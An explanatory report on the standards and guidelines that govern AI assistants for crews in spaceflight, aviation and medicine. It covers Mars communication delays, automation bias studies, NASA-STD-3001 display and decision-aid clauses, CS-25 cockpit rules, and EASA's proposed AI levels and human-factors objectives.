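# Design standards and guidelines for AI assistants in spaceflight, aviation and medicine

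## What is an AI assistant for a crew, and why does its design need rules?

An AI assistant is software that uses AI to inform or advise people at work, or to act on their behalf. In spaceflight, aviation and medicine, the end user may be an astronaut, pilot, air traffic controller or clinician. The assistant helps them notice that something is wrong, work out why, and choose a response. Rules for these assistants are still forming. European aviation has the most detailed proposals, medicine relies on medical device law, and spaceflight has general standards for crew displays and controls, plus a small body of experiments.

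The need is easiest to see in spaceflight, because the crew may have nobody else to ask in time. Suppose four astronauts are on their way to Mars and the carbon dioxide reading in their cabin has risen slowly for two days without crossing any alarm limit. The cause could be a failing scrubber (the machine that removes the gas), a blocked fan, a drifting sensor, or a crew that has been exercising more than usual. On the International Space Station (ISS), a controller in Houston would probably have spotted the trend first and called the crew within seconds.

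A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth when the planets are nearest and about 22 minutes when they are farthest apart, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Here is the first livestream from Mars* (2023). In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd (2022) modelled four missions leaving Earth in 2039 and got one-way delays of 15 to 21 minutes during the stay at Mars. A crew that asked Earth a question would wait at least twice that long for the answer. In each modelled mission, interference from the Sun also disrupted the link for one stretch of two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft well ahead of Earth on its orbit could get signals around the Sun, but it would add about five minutes each way.

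A crew's safety currently depends heavily on people on the ground. *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 80 specialists, with over 600 years of combined experience on the International Space Station's systems, watch its data every day, and that the astronauts typically do not see this data. Over the station's life, an average of 1.7 anomalies a year have needed urgent diagnosis by Mission Control, and the rate was 3 to 4 a year while the station was new. On 10 of 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on Mission Control during a significant anomaly. A Mars mission would last about three years, so even the station's lifetime average implies about five such events, though this estimate is rough because the rate comes from a different vehicle.

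*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of these events would unfold far from Earth. In 2013, a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut itself down. Controllers restarted it, but the loop was still too cold, and they worked on the problem around the clock for 12 days before a spacewalk to replace the pump module. With a 20-minute one-way communication delay, four astronauts would have had to sort through about 30 alarms themselves. Two would have run the restart procedure, one performing it and one checking, while the other two decided which equipment to switch off before it overheated.

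The same researchers estimate how duties would move from ground to crew as the round-trip delay grows. At 5 to 10 seconds, controllers start to lose the ability to catch a crew member's mistake. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes, the crew does all the minute-to-minute work of managing the vehicle. The researchers had no mission data for delays above three seconds, so these steps are informed guesses.

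### What an assistant could do that an alarm or an autopilot cannot

Buckland and colleagues divide the response to an anomaly into detecting it, diagnosing it, deciding on an intervention and carrying it out. An assistant could help with any of these steps.

A fixed alarm compares the carbon dioxide reading with one limit, so it doesn't sound during a slow drift until the reading crosses that limit, and it doesn't identify the cause. An assistant could compare the trend with fan speed, scrubber temperature and the crew's exercise schedule, and flag the drift days earlier. It could rank the possible causes and name the observation that would distinguish them, such as a reading from a handheld meter. It could then recommend a procedure and estimate how long the crew has before the air becomes harmful. It could also switch to a backup scrubber, either after a crew member approves or on its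 own. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into levels by how much authority passes from person to machine.

An autopilot also acts, but within narrow limits. It holds a heading or altitude that the pilot has chosen, and it does not diagnose why an engine has lost thrust. Spacecraft carry comparable software that detects certain known faults and runs a preloaded response, but this works only for faults that somebody foresaw. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, describes the station's response procedures as "one failure deep", whereas flight controllers also consider common causes, the next-worst outcome and the time left before harm.

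NASA wants help with faults that nobody foresaw. In a request for information with a deadline of 18 February 2026, it asked US organisations about AI that could generate fault hypotheses, put together new procedures and give the crew explanations they can understand. The test systems include carbon dioxide scrubbers, and NASA was not yet offering a contract (Military Aerospace, *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*). One existing prototype, Daphne-AT, detects and diagnoses anomalies and recommends responses (Texas A&M University, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Treatment during Long Duration Exploration Missions*). NASA is also testing an offline assistant to help crews diagnose and treat illness (Tarre, 2026, *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*) and a proof-of-concept medical robot developed with Google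 (Dille, 2026, *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*).

The most detailed worked example starts from a real false alarm. On 14 January 2015 the ISS sounded a toxic-atmosphere alarm for a possible ammonia leak. Software shut off ventilation and the crew retreated to the Russian segment. Controllers noticed that the signs they would expect from a real leak were missing, and they traced the alarm to a faulty data-handling unit. Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, moved the event to a ship bound for Mars and gave the controllers' part to an assistant:

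1. Preloaded software isolates the air, and the assistant directs the crew to a safe area.
2. The assistant asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze or droplets. Nobody did, which makes a real leak less likely without ruling it out, so the isolation stays in force.
3. A small flying robot enters the closed module and measures no ammonia at the suspect spot. Separate diagnostics show the data unit in an inconsistent state, and a false indication becomes the leading explanation.
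4. The crew authorises a restart of the unit, which clears the alarm. The assistant still does not declare the module safe. That takes an independent air measurement and the crew's confirmation.

In the design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the assistant may choose from a fixed catalogue of actions that gather information. Actions that change the vehicle need crew approval, except for emergency responses that engineers approved in advance. Their prototype ran the whole sequence with a tabletop robot as the voice, a wheeled robot in place of the flying one, and a simulated ammonia reading. This shows that the parts can work together, but whether a crew would diagnose faults faster or more accurately with the assistant is untested.

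### How people come to rely on a machine too much or too little

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, supplies four concepts that recur throughout the rules.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, and the pilot became disoriented as the Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet. Sellen and Horvitz (2023) use the case in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* to show what happens when a person who has not been actively involved suddenly has to take over.

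Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person. It is very high for four astronauts sorting through 30 alarms while restarting a pump. An assistant should reduce workload, but may not. Wu (2025), in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, cites earlier research in which automation made people's tasks harder and more complex, especially when something had already gone wrong and the designers had neglected how people and systems would work together.

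Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. A dermatologist with calibrated trust accepts an assistant's advice on the common rashes it handles well and double-checks its advice on a rare disease it often gets wrong. People can also trust a system too much or too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance from disuse, in which people stop using an aid, often because of its false alarms.

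Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its silence, without checking other evidence. A pilot who never looks at the fuel gauge because no warning has sounded makes an error of omission, and a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine on the system's advice makes an error of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, and describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort. High mental workload appears to make people especially likely to skip independent checks, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. An emergency on a spacecraft puts the crew under that kind of workload.

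Wrong suggestions from an AI can sharply reduce radiologists' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate, so these numbers do not carry over to a working hospital, but they make it hard to argue that expertise alone is enough protection.

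### Why a fluent wrong answer is a different hazard from a failed instrument

When an instrument fails, its reading usually freezes, jumps out of range or disagrees with a second sensor. Engineers can list most of the ways it can fail before anyone flies with it. Its reading also indicates one specific thing, which a crew can check. The 2015 alarm indicated only that ammonia was present, and controllers had reason to doubt it because the expected signs of a leak were missing.

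A language model can support a wrong answer with a plausible mechanism, a procedure to follow and a source, and several of its statements may be true. The wording may be no different from that of a correct answer, so the reader has to check the substance, and tired or busy people tend to skip that check.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an assistant's answer with its cited sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer. With the assistant, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

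When physicians had started out right and the assistant was wrong, those who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25, but those who thought a citation backed the assistant kept it only 8 times out of 23. These groups are small, and the experimenters did not assign which citations would look convincing, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The assistant also ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model well behind today's best. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but that is no reason to expect physicians to resist the remaining ones any better.

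It is less clear how much of the danger comes from fluency itself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* assumes that fluent explanations make a system more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the added risk from fluency plausible but finds no direct test of it in the clinical studies it covers.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues try to limit the hazard through the design of their prototype. The language model handles conversation with the crew and proposes steps, while separate software with fixed rules keeps the official record of the fault and ranks the causes. That record distinguishes between a measurement of zero ammonia, a failed measurement and no measurement, which a fluent summary could easily confuse.

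### Which documents bind a designer

NASA-funded research usually calls an AI assistant for a crew a "virtual assistant". Woodruff, Beebe and colleagues (2021) wrote in *3D Interactive Model of HERA to Support ECLSS Anomaly Resolution* that standards and guidelines for these assistants "must be created first" if crews are to use them. Documents called standards or guidelines vary widely in how binding they are.

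| Kind of text | Who issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and agencies acting under powers that legislatures give them | Binds everyone it covers |
| Requirement | A regulator, or a customer such as NASA | Binds when a law or contract imposes it; usually contains the word "shall" |
| Means of compliance | A regulator such as EASA | Optional; a designer who follows it has an accepted way to meet the requirement, and may propose another |
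| Industry standard | Bodies such as SAE International or the International Organization for Standardization | Voluntary, unless a law or contract demands it |
| Guideline | Regulators, agencies, professional societies, companies | Advice; usually contains the word "should" |
| Research recommendation | The researchers who ran a study | None |

The boundaries are less firm than a table suggests. A means of compliance is officially optional, but proposing a different one takes time and argument, so many manufacturers treat it as the rule. NASA-STD-3001, the agency's standard for crew health and performance, binds NASA's own programmes and, through contracts, the companies that build for them, even though it is not a law.

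A proposed requirement can also become binding over time. Wu describes a 2023 study of spacecraft maintenance that produced 24 candidate requirements, including 18 new ones and six revisions to NASA-STD-3001. Nobody has to follow the candidates, but if NASA adopts one, the next spacecraft builder may have to prove that its design complies.

The texts on AI assistants, whether binding or not, cover three parts of the design. The interface is what the assistant shows and how it alerts people. Dialogue is how it listens and speaks, what vocabulary it uses, and whether it may interrupt. Explanation is what it tells the end user about its reasons, evidence and uncertainty. In the carbon dioxide case, the interface determines whether the crew sees the drift, dialogue determines whether the assistant raises it during a meal or waits, and explanation determines whether anyone can tell a worn scrubber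 from a bad sensor.

A binding rule may not improve any of this, because a regulator can impose it before anyone has watched a crew use a design that meets it. Direct evidence from spaceflight research is scarce. Karasinski (2025) reviewed 52 studies for NASA and found 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of communication delay. Eleven of those characterised the risk, and only four tested a way of reducing it.

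## Which display, control and alerting rules already apply in spacecraft and cockpits?

NASA's rules for crew displays, controls and alarms are in Volume 2 of NASA-STD-3001. The current text is Revision F, which NASA (2026) approved on 14 July. Its 389 pages also cover cabin air, hatches, food and spacesuits, so screens and software take up only a small part. In Europe, the corresponding rules for large aeroplanes are a few paragraphs of CS-25, EASA's certification specifications. An assistant built into either kind of vehicle would have to meet these rules whether or not it used AI.

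### How NASA's standard comes to bind a spacecraft

Each requirement has a number and a sentence containing "shall". V2 10006, for example, reads "Operational nomenclature shall be standardized throughout a system." A rationale in italics usually follows, giving the purpose and some advice, but a designer only has to satisfy the "shall" sentence. According to NASA's *OCHMO Human Spaceflight Standards Newsletter* (2023), most of the requirements state a result but not how to achieve it. This makes them fairly easy to apply to new technology, since the same limit on crew errors can apply to a paper checklist and a language model.

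A requirement reaches a particular spacecraft in four steps:

1. The programme works out which requirements apply to its mission, given factors such as the destination, the duration and the time needed to reach medical care on Earth. All of them apply unless the responsible NASA authority agrees otherwise.
2. The programme may ask to change or relax a requirement, which NASA calls tailoring. The Office of the Chief Health and Medical Officer has to approve the change.
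3. The programme writes the result into its own, more detailed requirements and into its contracts.
4. The programme verifies the finished design by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection. If the design falls short, the programme needs a waiver.

Because of tailoring, two spacecraft built under the same standard can have different rules. A programme whose crew can always call mission control could reasonably ask for weaker requirements on diagnostic aids than a Mars programme could.

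The *Human Integration Design Handbook* (2010) follows the same chapter order as Volume 2 and gives designers background, data and research findings. It is guidance only. A companion volume from 2014 describes the methods NASA has used, such as task analysis, which breaks a job into small steps and lists the information each step needs.

Some of the requirements can only be checked by watching people use the system. NASA requires tests with human users throughout design (V2 3101) and sets numerical limits on the results:

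- **Errors (V2 10002).** Test users may make no error that could lead to a catastrophe. Otherwise, each user may get at most 5% of a task's steps wrong, and at most 10% of users may fail at any one step.
- **Workload (V2 5007).** Users rate their mental effort on the Bedford Workload Scale, which runs from 1 to 10. The rating must be 3 or less for normal tasks and 6 or less when part of the system has failed.
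- **Usability (V2 10001).** Users agree or disagree with eight statements, and the average score must be at least 85 out of 100. This is demanding. A user who chose the second-best answer to every statement would give the system 75.

### What the standard would require of an assistant

Crew interfaces must look and work consistently across systems (V2 10005), and everyone must use the same names for the same things (V2 10006). The rationale extends the naming rule to ground staff, inventories, commands, procedures and schematics. If the panel and the procedure both read "CO2 removal unit 2", an assistant that calls it "the second scrubber" breaks the rule, even though any astronaut would probably understand. A language model varies its wording by default, so a designer would have to constrain its wording.

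An assistant's screens would also have to meet the Display Standard in Appendix F, which covers laptops and tablets as well as fixed panels. The standard also covers commercial software that shows the vehicle's state and sends commands. The system must mark stale or missing data (V2 10020) and present critical information in a form that needs no mental arithmetic (V2 10113). If a crew command takes longer than a second, the system must show some sign of progress within the first second (V2 10022).

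Alerts come in five priorities: fire, other emergencies, warnings, cautions and advisories. Emergencies, warnings and cautions need both a light and a sound. The first repetition of an alarm plays 10 decibels below full volume so that it doesn't startle the crew. Astronauts can silence an alarm, suppress its light and sound while its text and logging continue, or inhibit it. Inhibiting an alert stops the monitoring behind it, so the system must periodically remind the crew which alerts they have inhibited (V2 10156).

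For error tolerance, NASA ranks preventing the error first, making it less likely and recoverable second, and limiting the damage third (V2 5053). The system must ask for confirmation before it completes a critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command (V2 10080). It must also let the crew detect and recover from mistakes (V2 10028), for instance by reversing a command.

Fourteen requirements deal with automated and robotic systems, and several of them fit an AI assistant closely:

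- The crew must be able to override the system and shut it down safely (V2 10165).
- The system must show its state, its health and a projection of its future state, including any expected drop in performance (V2 10161).
- The crew decides when to use a decision aid, and which kind (V2 10169).
- A decision aid must give explanations, rationales and the consequences of possible actions (V2 10170).
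- A decision aid must notify the crew when a problem is beyond its capability (V2 10171).

None of the fourteen applies when events move too fast for a person to intervene.

A separate clause, V2 9124, requires decision aids for repairs. These must help the crew with diagnosis, troubleshooting and carrying out procedures, and must suit the level of expertise that all crew members share. The rationale cites missions beyond low Earth orbit, where the ground cannot help continuously. It also recommends designing the system so that there are few possible failure points to choose between, and supporting each recommendation with relevant data. The clause does not require AI, since a printed troubleshooting tree might satisfy the "shall" sentence.

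The automation and decision-aid requirements use the terms "automated systems" and "decision aids" and never mention artificial intelligence. All fourteen automation requirements date from Revision D, approved in September 2023, when NASA overhauled its chapters on human performance and crew interfaces. The two revisions since then have not materially changed these requirements.

Under the Display Standard, information from an automated system "must avoid anthropomorphic phrasing". "I'm worried about the fan" would clearly fail this requirement, while "Probable cause: blocked fan" would pass. A spoken assistant that calls itself "I" would probably fail too, although the standard is for displays and NASA gives no examples.

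### The rules for large aircraft

CS 25.1302, which EASA introduced in 2007, covers equipment that pilots use from their seats. Strictly speaking, a certification specification is not law. It becomes binding on a manufacturer when EASA includes it in the certification basis, the list of requirements that a particular aircraft type must meet. The first three parts aim to reduce errors that the design itself provokes:

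- **(a)** Pilots must have the controls and information that their tasks require.
- **(b)** Controls and information must be clear, unambiguous and easy to reach for the task, and pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.
- **(c)** The equipment's behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and pilots must be able to intervene.

Part (d) presumes that the crew acts in good faith and that trained pilots will still make mistakes. As far as practicable, the equipment must let them manage errors reasonably expected in service, except errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand.

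EASA's acceptable means of compliance, AMC 25.1302, expands on this under four main headings: controls, presentation of information, system behaviour and error management. Under system behaviour, pilots should be able to remember enough about a system to know what it will do when they act or when the situation changes. Designers can manage errors by making them easy to notice and reverse, discouraging them with guards or confirmation steps, or building the system so that they do no harm. The AMC also ties the amount of scrutiny to how novel, complex and integrated a feature is, and an AI assistant would rate high on all three.

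CS 25.1322 governs alerts. It protects the alert colours by requiring designers to limit any other use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck, so that a red light keeps its meaning. The scheme is close to NASA's:

| Alert level | Spacecraft (NASA-STD-3001) | Large aircraft (CS 25.1322) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: life-threatening, act now | Flashing red, with siren or klaxon and speech | No separate level |
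| Warning: act now | Red, with an alternating tone | Red |
| Caution: needs attention, but action can wait | Yellow, with a steady repeating tone | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory: the crew should know | Blue, with an optional tone | Any colour except red or green |

CS 25.1322 also requires designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts. This could matter a great deal for an assistant that flags faint trends, because earlier alerts will more often be wrong.

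The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has nearly identical rules under the same numbers, 14 CFR 25.1302 and 25.1322. These federal regulations are directly binding. FAA advisory circulars serve roughly the same purpose as EASA's AMC.

The aviation rules have two gaps. First, CS 25.1302 applies only to installed equipment, so an assistant on a pilot's portable tablet falls under separate operating rules for electronic flight bags. NASA's Display Standard, by contrast, covers portable computers. Second, EASA has found that European air traffic rules contain no human-factors requirement for equipment design comparable to CS 25.1302. An AI assistant for controllers could therefore enter use without anyone having to show that its design limits errors, unless the air traffic provider or a new rule requires it.

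### Checking one assistant against the clauses

Suppose the carbon dioxide in the cabin of the four astronauts on their way to Mars has climbed from 1.8 to 2.2 millimetres of mercury (mmHg, a unit of pressure) in two days. NASA's limit is 3 mmHg, averaged over an hour (V2 6004), and the cabin will reach it in four days at the present rate. An assistant displays a message that CO2 removal unit 2 is losing performance, probably because of a blocked fan, and recommends a procedure for switching to the backup unit and then cleaning the fan.

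The existing clauses settle much of this. No airliner carries such a unit, but the aircraft rules would treat a similar message in much the same way.

| Feature | NASA-STD-3001 | CS-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the unit | Same as on the panel and in the procedure (V2 10006) | Clear and unambiguous (25.1302(b)) |
| Colour of the message | Blue, since it does not yet meet the criteria for a caution | Not red or green (25.1322) |
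| The reading behind it | Marked if stale or missing (V2 10020) | Crew has the information the task needs (25.1302(a)) |
| Feedback after the switch | Status within one second, or a sign of progress (V2 10022) | Crew can see the effects of its action (25.1302(b)) |
| Confirmation | Needed if the command is critical or hazardous (V2 10080) | One accepted way to discourage errors (AMC 25.1302) |
| Undo | Crew can detect and recover from a mistake (V2 10028) | Crew can manage errors (25.1302(d)) |
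| Reasons for the advice | Explanation, rationale and consequences (V2 10170) | No specific clause |

When the assistant reports that the fan is "probably" to blame, no clause requires it to show how likely that is or to list the other candidates. V2 10161 mentions uncertainty only in an example about projecting a system's future state, such as how far a rover's battery will take it. V2 10171 requires a notice when a problem is beyond the aid's capability, but this only works if the software can detect that it has reached its limits. A language model that confidently identifies the fan as the cause when the real fault is a drifting sensor would give no such notice. The rationale that V2 10170 calls for would not expose the mistake either, because the assistant can give a clear one for the wrong diagnosis.

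The test for crew errors has a similar weakness. NASA counts errors against the steps of a procedure, so if the assistant recommends the wrong procedure and an astronaut follows it perfectly, the count could be zero. NASA's definition of a design-induced error does include errors "due to inadequate information", so a strict evaluator could still object, but only if the test included cases where the assistant is wrong, which no clause explicitly requires.

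The assistant's advice may also change. If the crew asks the same question the next morning, the assistant might blame the sensor, either because new data came in or because the model simply produced a different answer. V2 10005 requires consistency in appearance, arrangement, location and operation, which does not clearly extend to the content of advice. CS 25.1302(c) is stricter here because it requires predictable behaviour, and advice that varies for no visible reason is hard to call predictable. Software updates add to the problem. NASA allows a programme to update its task analysis after certification when a design changes between missions, but on a three-year Mars mission a software update might arrive mid-flight.

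Designers can test a menu by trying every item, but they can't list every question a crew might ask an assistant, such as "Can we leave the fan until after the exercise session?" NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces*, an earlier web edition of the chapter, requires stored speech messages to be 100% intelligible and distinguishable from one another (V2 10052). That test is sensible for a fixed set of recorded alarms, but an assistant that composes its own sentences has no fixed set to test. Another requirement sets 90% word recognition for critical voice communications (V2 10091), but a note says it is not meant for speech recognition software, so how well the assistant must understand the astronaut is left to other guidance on speech interfaces.

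It is also unclear whether the assistant may offer advice without being asked. The alert rules allow it to report the rising carbon dioxide, but V2 10169 lets the crew decide when to use a decision aid, and an unrequested recommendation may take that choice away. A cautious designer could have the assistant issue only the advisory automatically and show the diagnosis when a crew member presses a button.

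### Are the existing rules enough for simple assistance?

EASA considers the existing rules sufficient for Level 1A, the lowest level in its classification, where AI helps a person gather or analyse information. Its new human-factors objectives for AI are aimed at higher levels. The argument is that a pilot looking at a trend line or a highlighted reading needs legible text, the right colour, an unambiguous meaning and a way to recover from a mistake, whatever software produced the display. The existing rules already cover these needs, and manufacturers and regulators know how to apply them. A second set of rules for the same display would add cost and might contradict the first. NASA's approach lends this argument some support, because limits on workload and error rates apply to any technology.

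A counterargument is that even simple output can mislead people badly. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the assistant only suggested a rating, with no conversation or changing interface, yet its wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. They needed some indication of when to doubt a suggestion, and a better font or colour would hardly have helped. No clause in CS 25.1302 specifically requires such an indication.

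An assistant can also easily go beyond Level 1A in EASA's scheme. A graph of carbon dioxide over two days is analysis, which is within Level 1A. A ranked list of causes is arguably still analysis, but a tired crew may well treat the top entry as an instruction. If the assistant recommends a procedure, as in the worked example, it is supporting a decision and is no longer at Level 1A.

EASA's position looks sound for an assistant with a small, fixed range of outputs that the crew can check against another instrument, because testers can cover the whole range, including the wrong outputs, and the old rules on clarity and error recovery are mostly sufficient. It looks much weaker for software that produces a diagnosis the crew can't quickly check, even if a regulator would still class the result as information. NASA's standard goes somewhat further than the aircraft rules, since it already requires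 reasons and a notice of limits. It specifies the pitch of the fire siren but sets no measure for either of these requirements.

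## What does Europe's aviation regulator propose to require of AI assistants?

EASA has drafted guidance on when an assistant should challenge a pilot and what it should do once the pilot has overruled it, neither of which CS 25.1302 covers. None of the drafts was binding as of September 2026. The most detailed is Issue 2 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which EASA published in March 2024. It contains 34 human-factors objectives (HF-01 to HF-34). Each sets out what the applicant (the company seeking approval) "should" do, and most come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, an early indication of what EASA expects to accept.

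### Who decides, and who acts?

At Level 1 of EASA's scheme, the software supports a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person watches and can override any of them. At Level 3, it acts on its own authority, and a person steps in only when needed for safety, or not at all.

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which EASA (2026) wrote for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, includes a Level 0 that is not in Issue 2. Level 0 covers software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user or contributing to a decision. The table's Level 0 example is an illustration, and the other examples come from Issue 2.

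| Level | Example | End user's authority | Human-factors work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software that sorts engine data for later study and shows the pilots nothing | No decision involved | No direct interaction to design |
| 1A | A display that picks out nearby traffic | Full | Existing rules, such as CS 25.1302 |
| 1B | A suggested diversion or radio frequency | Full | Adds objectives on explanation |
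| 2A | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | Full | Adds objectives on feedback, interaction, errors and failures |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot | Partial | Adds shared awareness, argument and reallocation of tasks |
| 3A | Several drones under one operator on the ground, who steps in after an alert | Limited | More than Level 2; not yet written in Issue 2 |
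| 3B | A flight with no pilot anywhere | None | None during operation |

The work grows because the pilot's job changes. A traffic display barely changes that job, but when an assistant suggests a diversion, the pilot has to judge the suggestion and needs to know the reasons for it. At Level 2A, the machine acts on a division of tasks that the designers fixed in advance. The pilot mainly needs to see what it is doing, and EASA does not regard conversation as essential. At Level 2B, the division of tasks can change during the flight, so the pilot and the machine have to communicate.

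An assistant is classified by its most capable function. If it suggests diversions and can also fly the chosen one by itself, the whole product is at least Level 2A, even if the pilots never use the automatic function. In case of doubt, the applicant should choose the higher level. The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is still unclear. EASA puts software that automatically carries out a pilot's decision at Level 2A, but also says that some automatic action may occur at Level 1, depending on how the operator uses the system. A manufacturer could save a lot of work by arguing for Level 1B, so the final rules will need a clearer boundary.

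A system's level is separate from how much harm its failure could do. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept no supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in grades A or B, and it will accept unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled examples) only in grade D. EASA might therefore not approve even a Level 1A display if a wrong reading could bring down the aircraft.

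Pilots' unions object to sharing any authority with AI. In Halldale's article on the proposals, *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 2B, where the machine makes some decisions itself. EASA's defence is that the end user can still intervene in every action and stays accountable for the operation. This is reasonable in principle, but a pilot who has a few seconds to veto a manoeuvre has less authority than the word "override" suggests. The agency partly concedes this in its 2026 conference paper, which states that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

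### From concept paper to binding rule

Issue 2 is part of the AI Roadmap 2.0, which EASA set out in May 2023. Waller's EASA presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives 2024 to 2027 as the phase in which the agency turns its guidance into rules while extending the guidance to new techniques. The rulemaking's reference number, RMT.0742, appears in most of the documents.

The first formal proposal under it is NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It sets out generic specifications on assurance (evidence that the system works as intended), human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 AI in all areas of aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September.

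A second proposal will connect the generic specifications to the rules for each domain, which would give the specifications force. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. The EASA terms of reference for the task list the regulations that may change, including those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes. EASA can issue means of compliance itself, but only the European Commission can amend those regulations, so binding duties will probably not come soon.

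The third text is Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released as a proposal on 3 June and opened for comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules.

The NPA keeps Issue 2's sorting of AI systems by authority, its emphasis on human factors and explanation, and its cap on how critical a system may be at first. EASA told Halldale that the NPA also rules out learning during operation. Engineers would train a model on the ground, freeze it, and send any update through a documented change process. An assistant could not adjust its diagnoses after each flight, even if that would improve them. This choice is understandable for a regulator that has to approve a fixed product, and it removes one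 way advice could vary from day to day.

More significantly, EASA announced in 2024 that rulemaking task RMT.0742 would give the concept paper's guidance more legal weight by turning it into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance. The objectives below use the numbering and wording of Issue 2, but a final rule may merge, weaken or drop some of them.

Issue 2 can still affect a product before any of this happens. EASA may cite it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a particular project will show compliance. A non-binding objective could therefore appear in the project terms of a manufacturer seeking approval for an AI function today.

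### What would a virtual co-pilot have to do?

EASA wrote the first nine objectives mainly for Level 2B, and they describe a teammate. Suppose a single pilot and a virtual co-pilot are flying an airliner to Lisbon. Thunderstorms are approaching the airport, the plane has fuel for only one diversion, and the pilot intends to continue.

The assistant first needs its own picture of the flight (HF-01), including the weather, the aircraft, the pilot's condition and a projection of what comes next. EASA calls this a "situation representation" rather than "situation awareness" to avoid personifying the software. The assistant then has to strengthen the pilot's awareness (HF-02), and it should focus on what matters for the flight. On the way to Lisbon, that includes the storm's speed but probably not the cabin temperature.

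Under HF-03, the assistant should share situation awareness with the pilot. The shared picture should reflect the pilot's, and the assistant should be able to change its own picture when the pilot asks. This helps when the pilot has seen something the sensors missed. But if the pilot wrongly believes that the storm is moving away, an assistant that adopts this belief can no longer warn about the storm. On China Airlines Flight 006, a system that shared the disoriented pilot's picture would have been wrong too. A safer reading of HF-03 is that the assistant should keep its own estimate while recording and displaying the disagreement, but Issue 2 does not make this explicit.

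Under HF-04, the existing practice of having a second person check certain actions also applies to the assistant. If procedures require someone to validate a decision the assistant makes, it must ask the pilot for a cross-check early enough for the pilot to understand the decision and stop it. For instance, the assistant might show the pilot a new route to Faro and wait for the cross-check before entering it.

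Two objectives deal with complex situations. In normal operations, the assistant should recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one (HF-05). This is meant to counter cognitive tunnelling, in which a busy person fixes on one solution and stops looking for others. The assistant would compare continuing with diverting to Faro on factors such as time, distance and workload, and be ready to give its reasons. The pilot can accept or refuse, and the assistant must "process and act upon" a refusal. Issue 2 does not specify whether the assistant may raise the matter again. Silence would be dangerous if the storm sped up five minutes later, but pilots would soon ignore or switch off an assistant that repeated itself every minute. It seems sensible to allow a second attempt only when there is new evidence.

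In abnormal operations, HF-06 would require the assistant to identify the problem, share a diagnosis with its root cause, set out a remedy and the consequences, and take account of the pilot's counter-arguments. The means of compliance deals mostly with failures of the assistant itself and of the services it depends on, such as a dead transmitter that prevents an AI controller's instructions from reaching aircraft. This is much narrower than the requirement, which on its own sounds like the diagnostic help a Mars crew would want. A manufacturer could follow the means of compliance closely and still show little about whether the assistant diagnoses engine trouble correctly.

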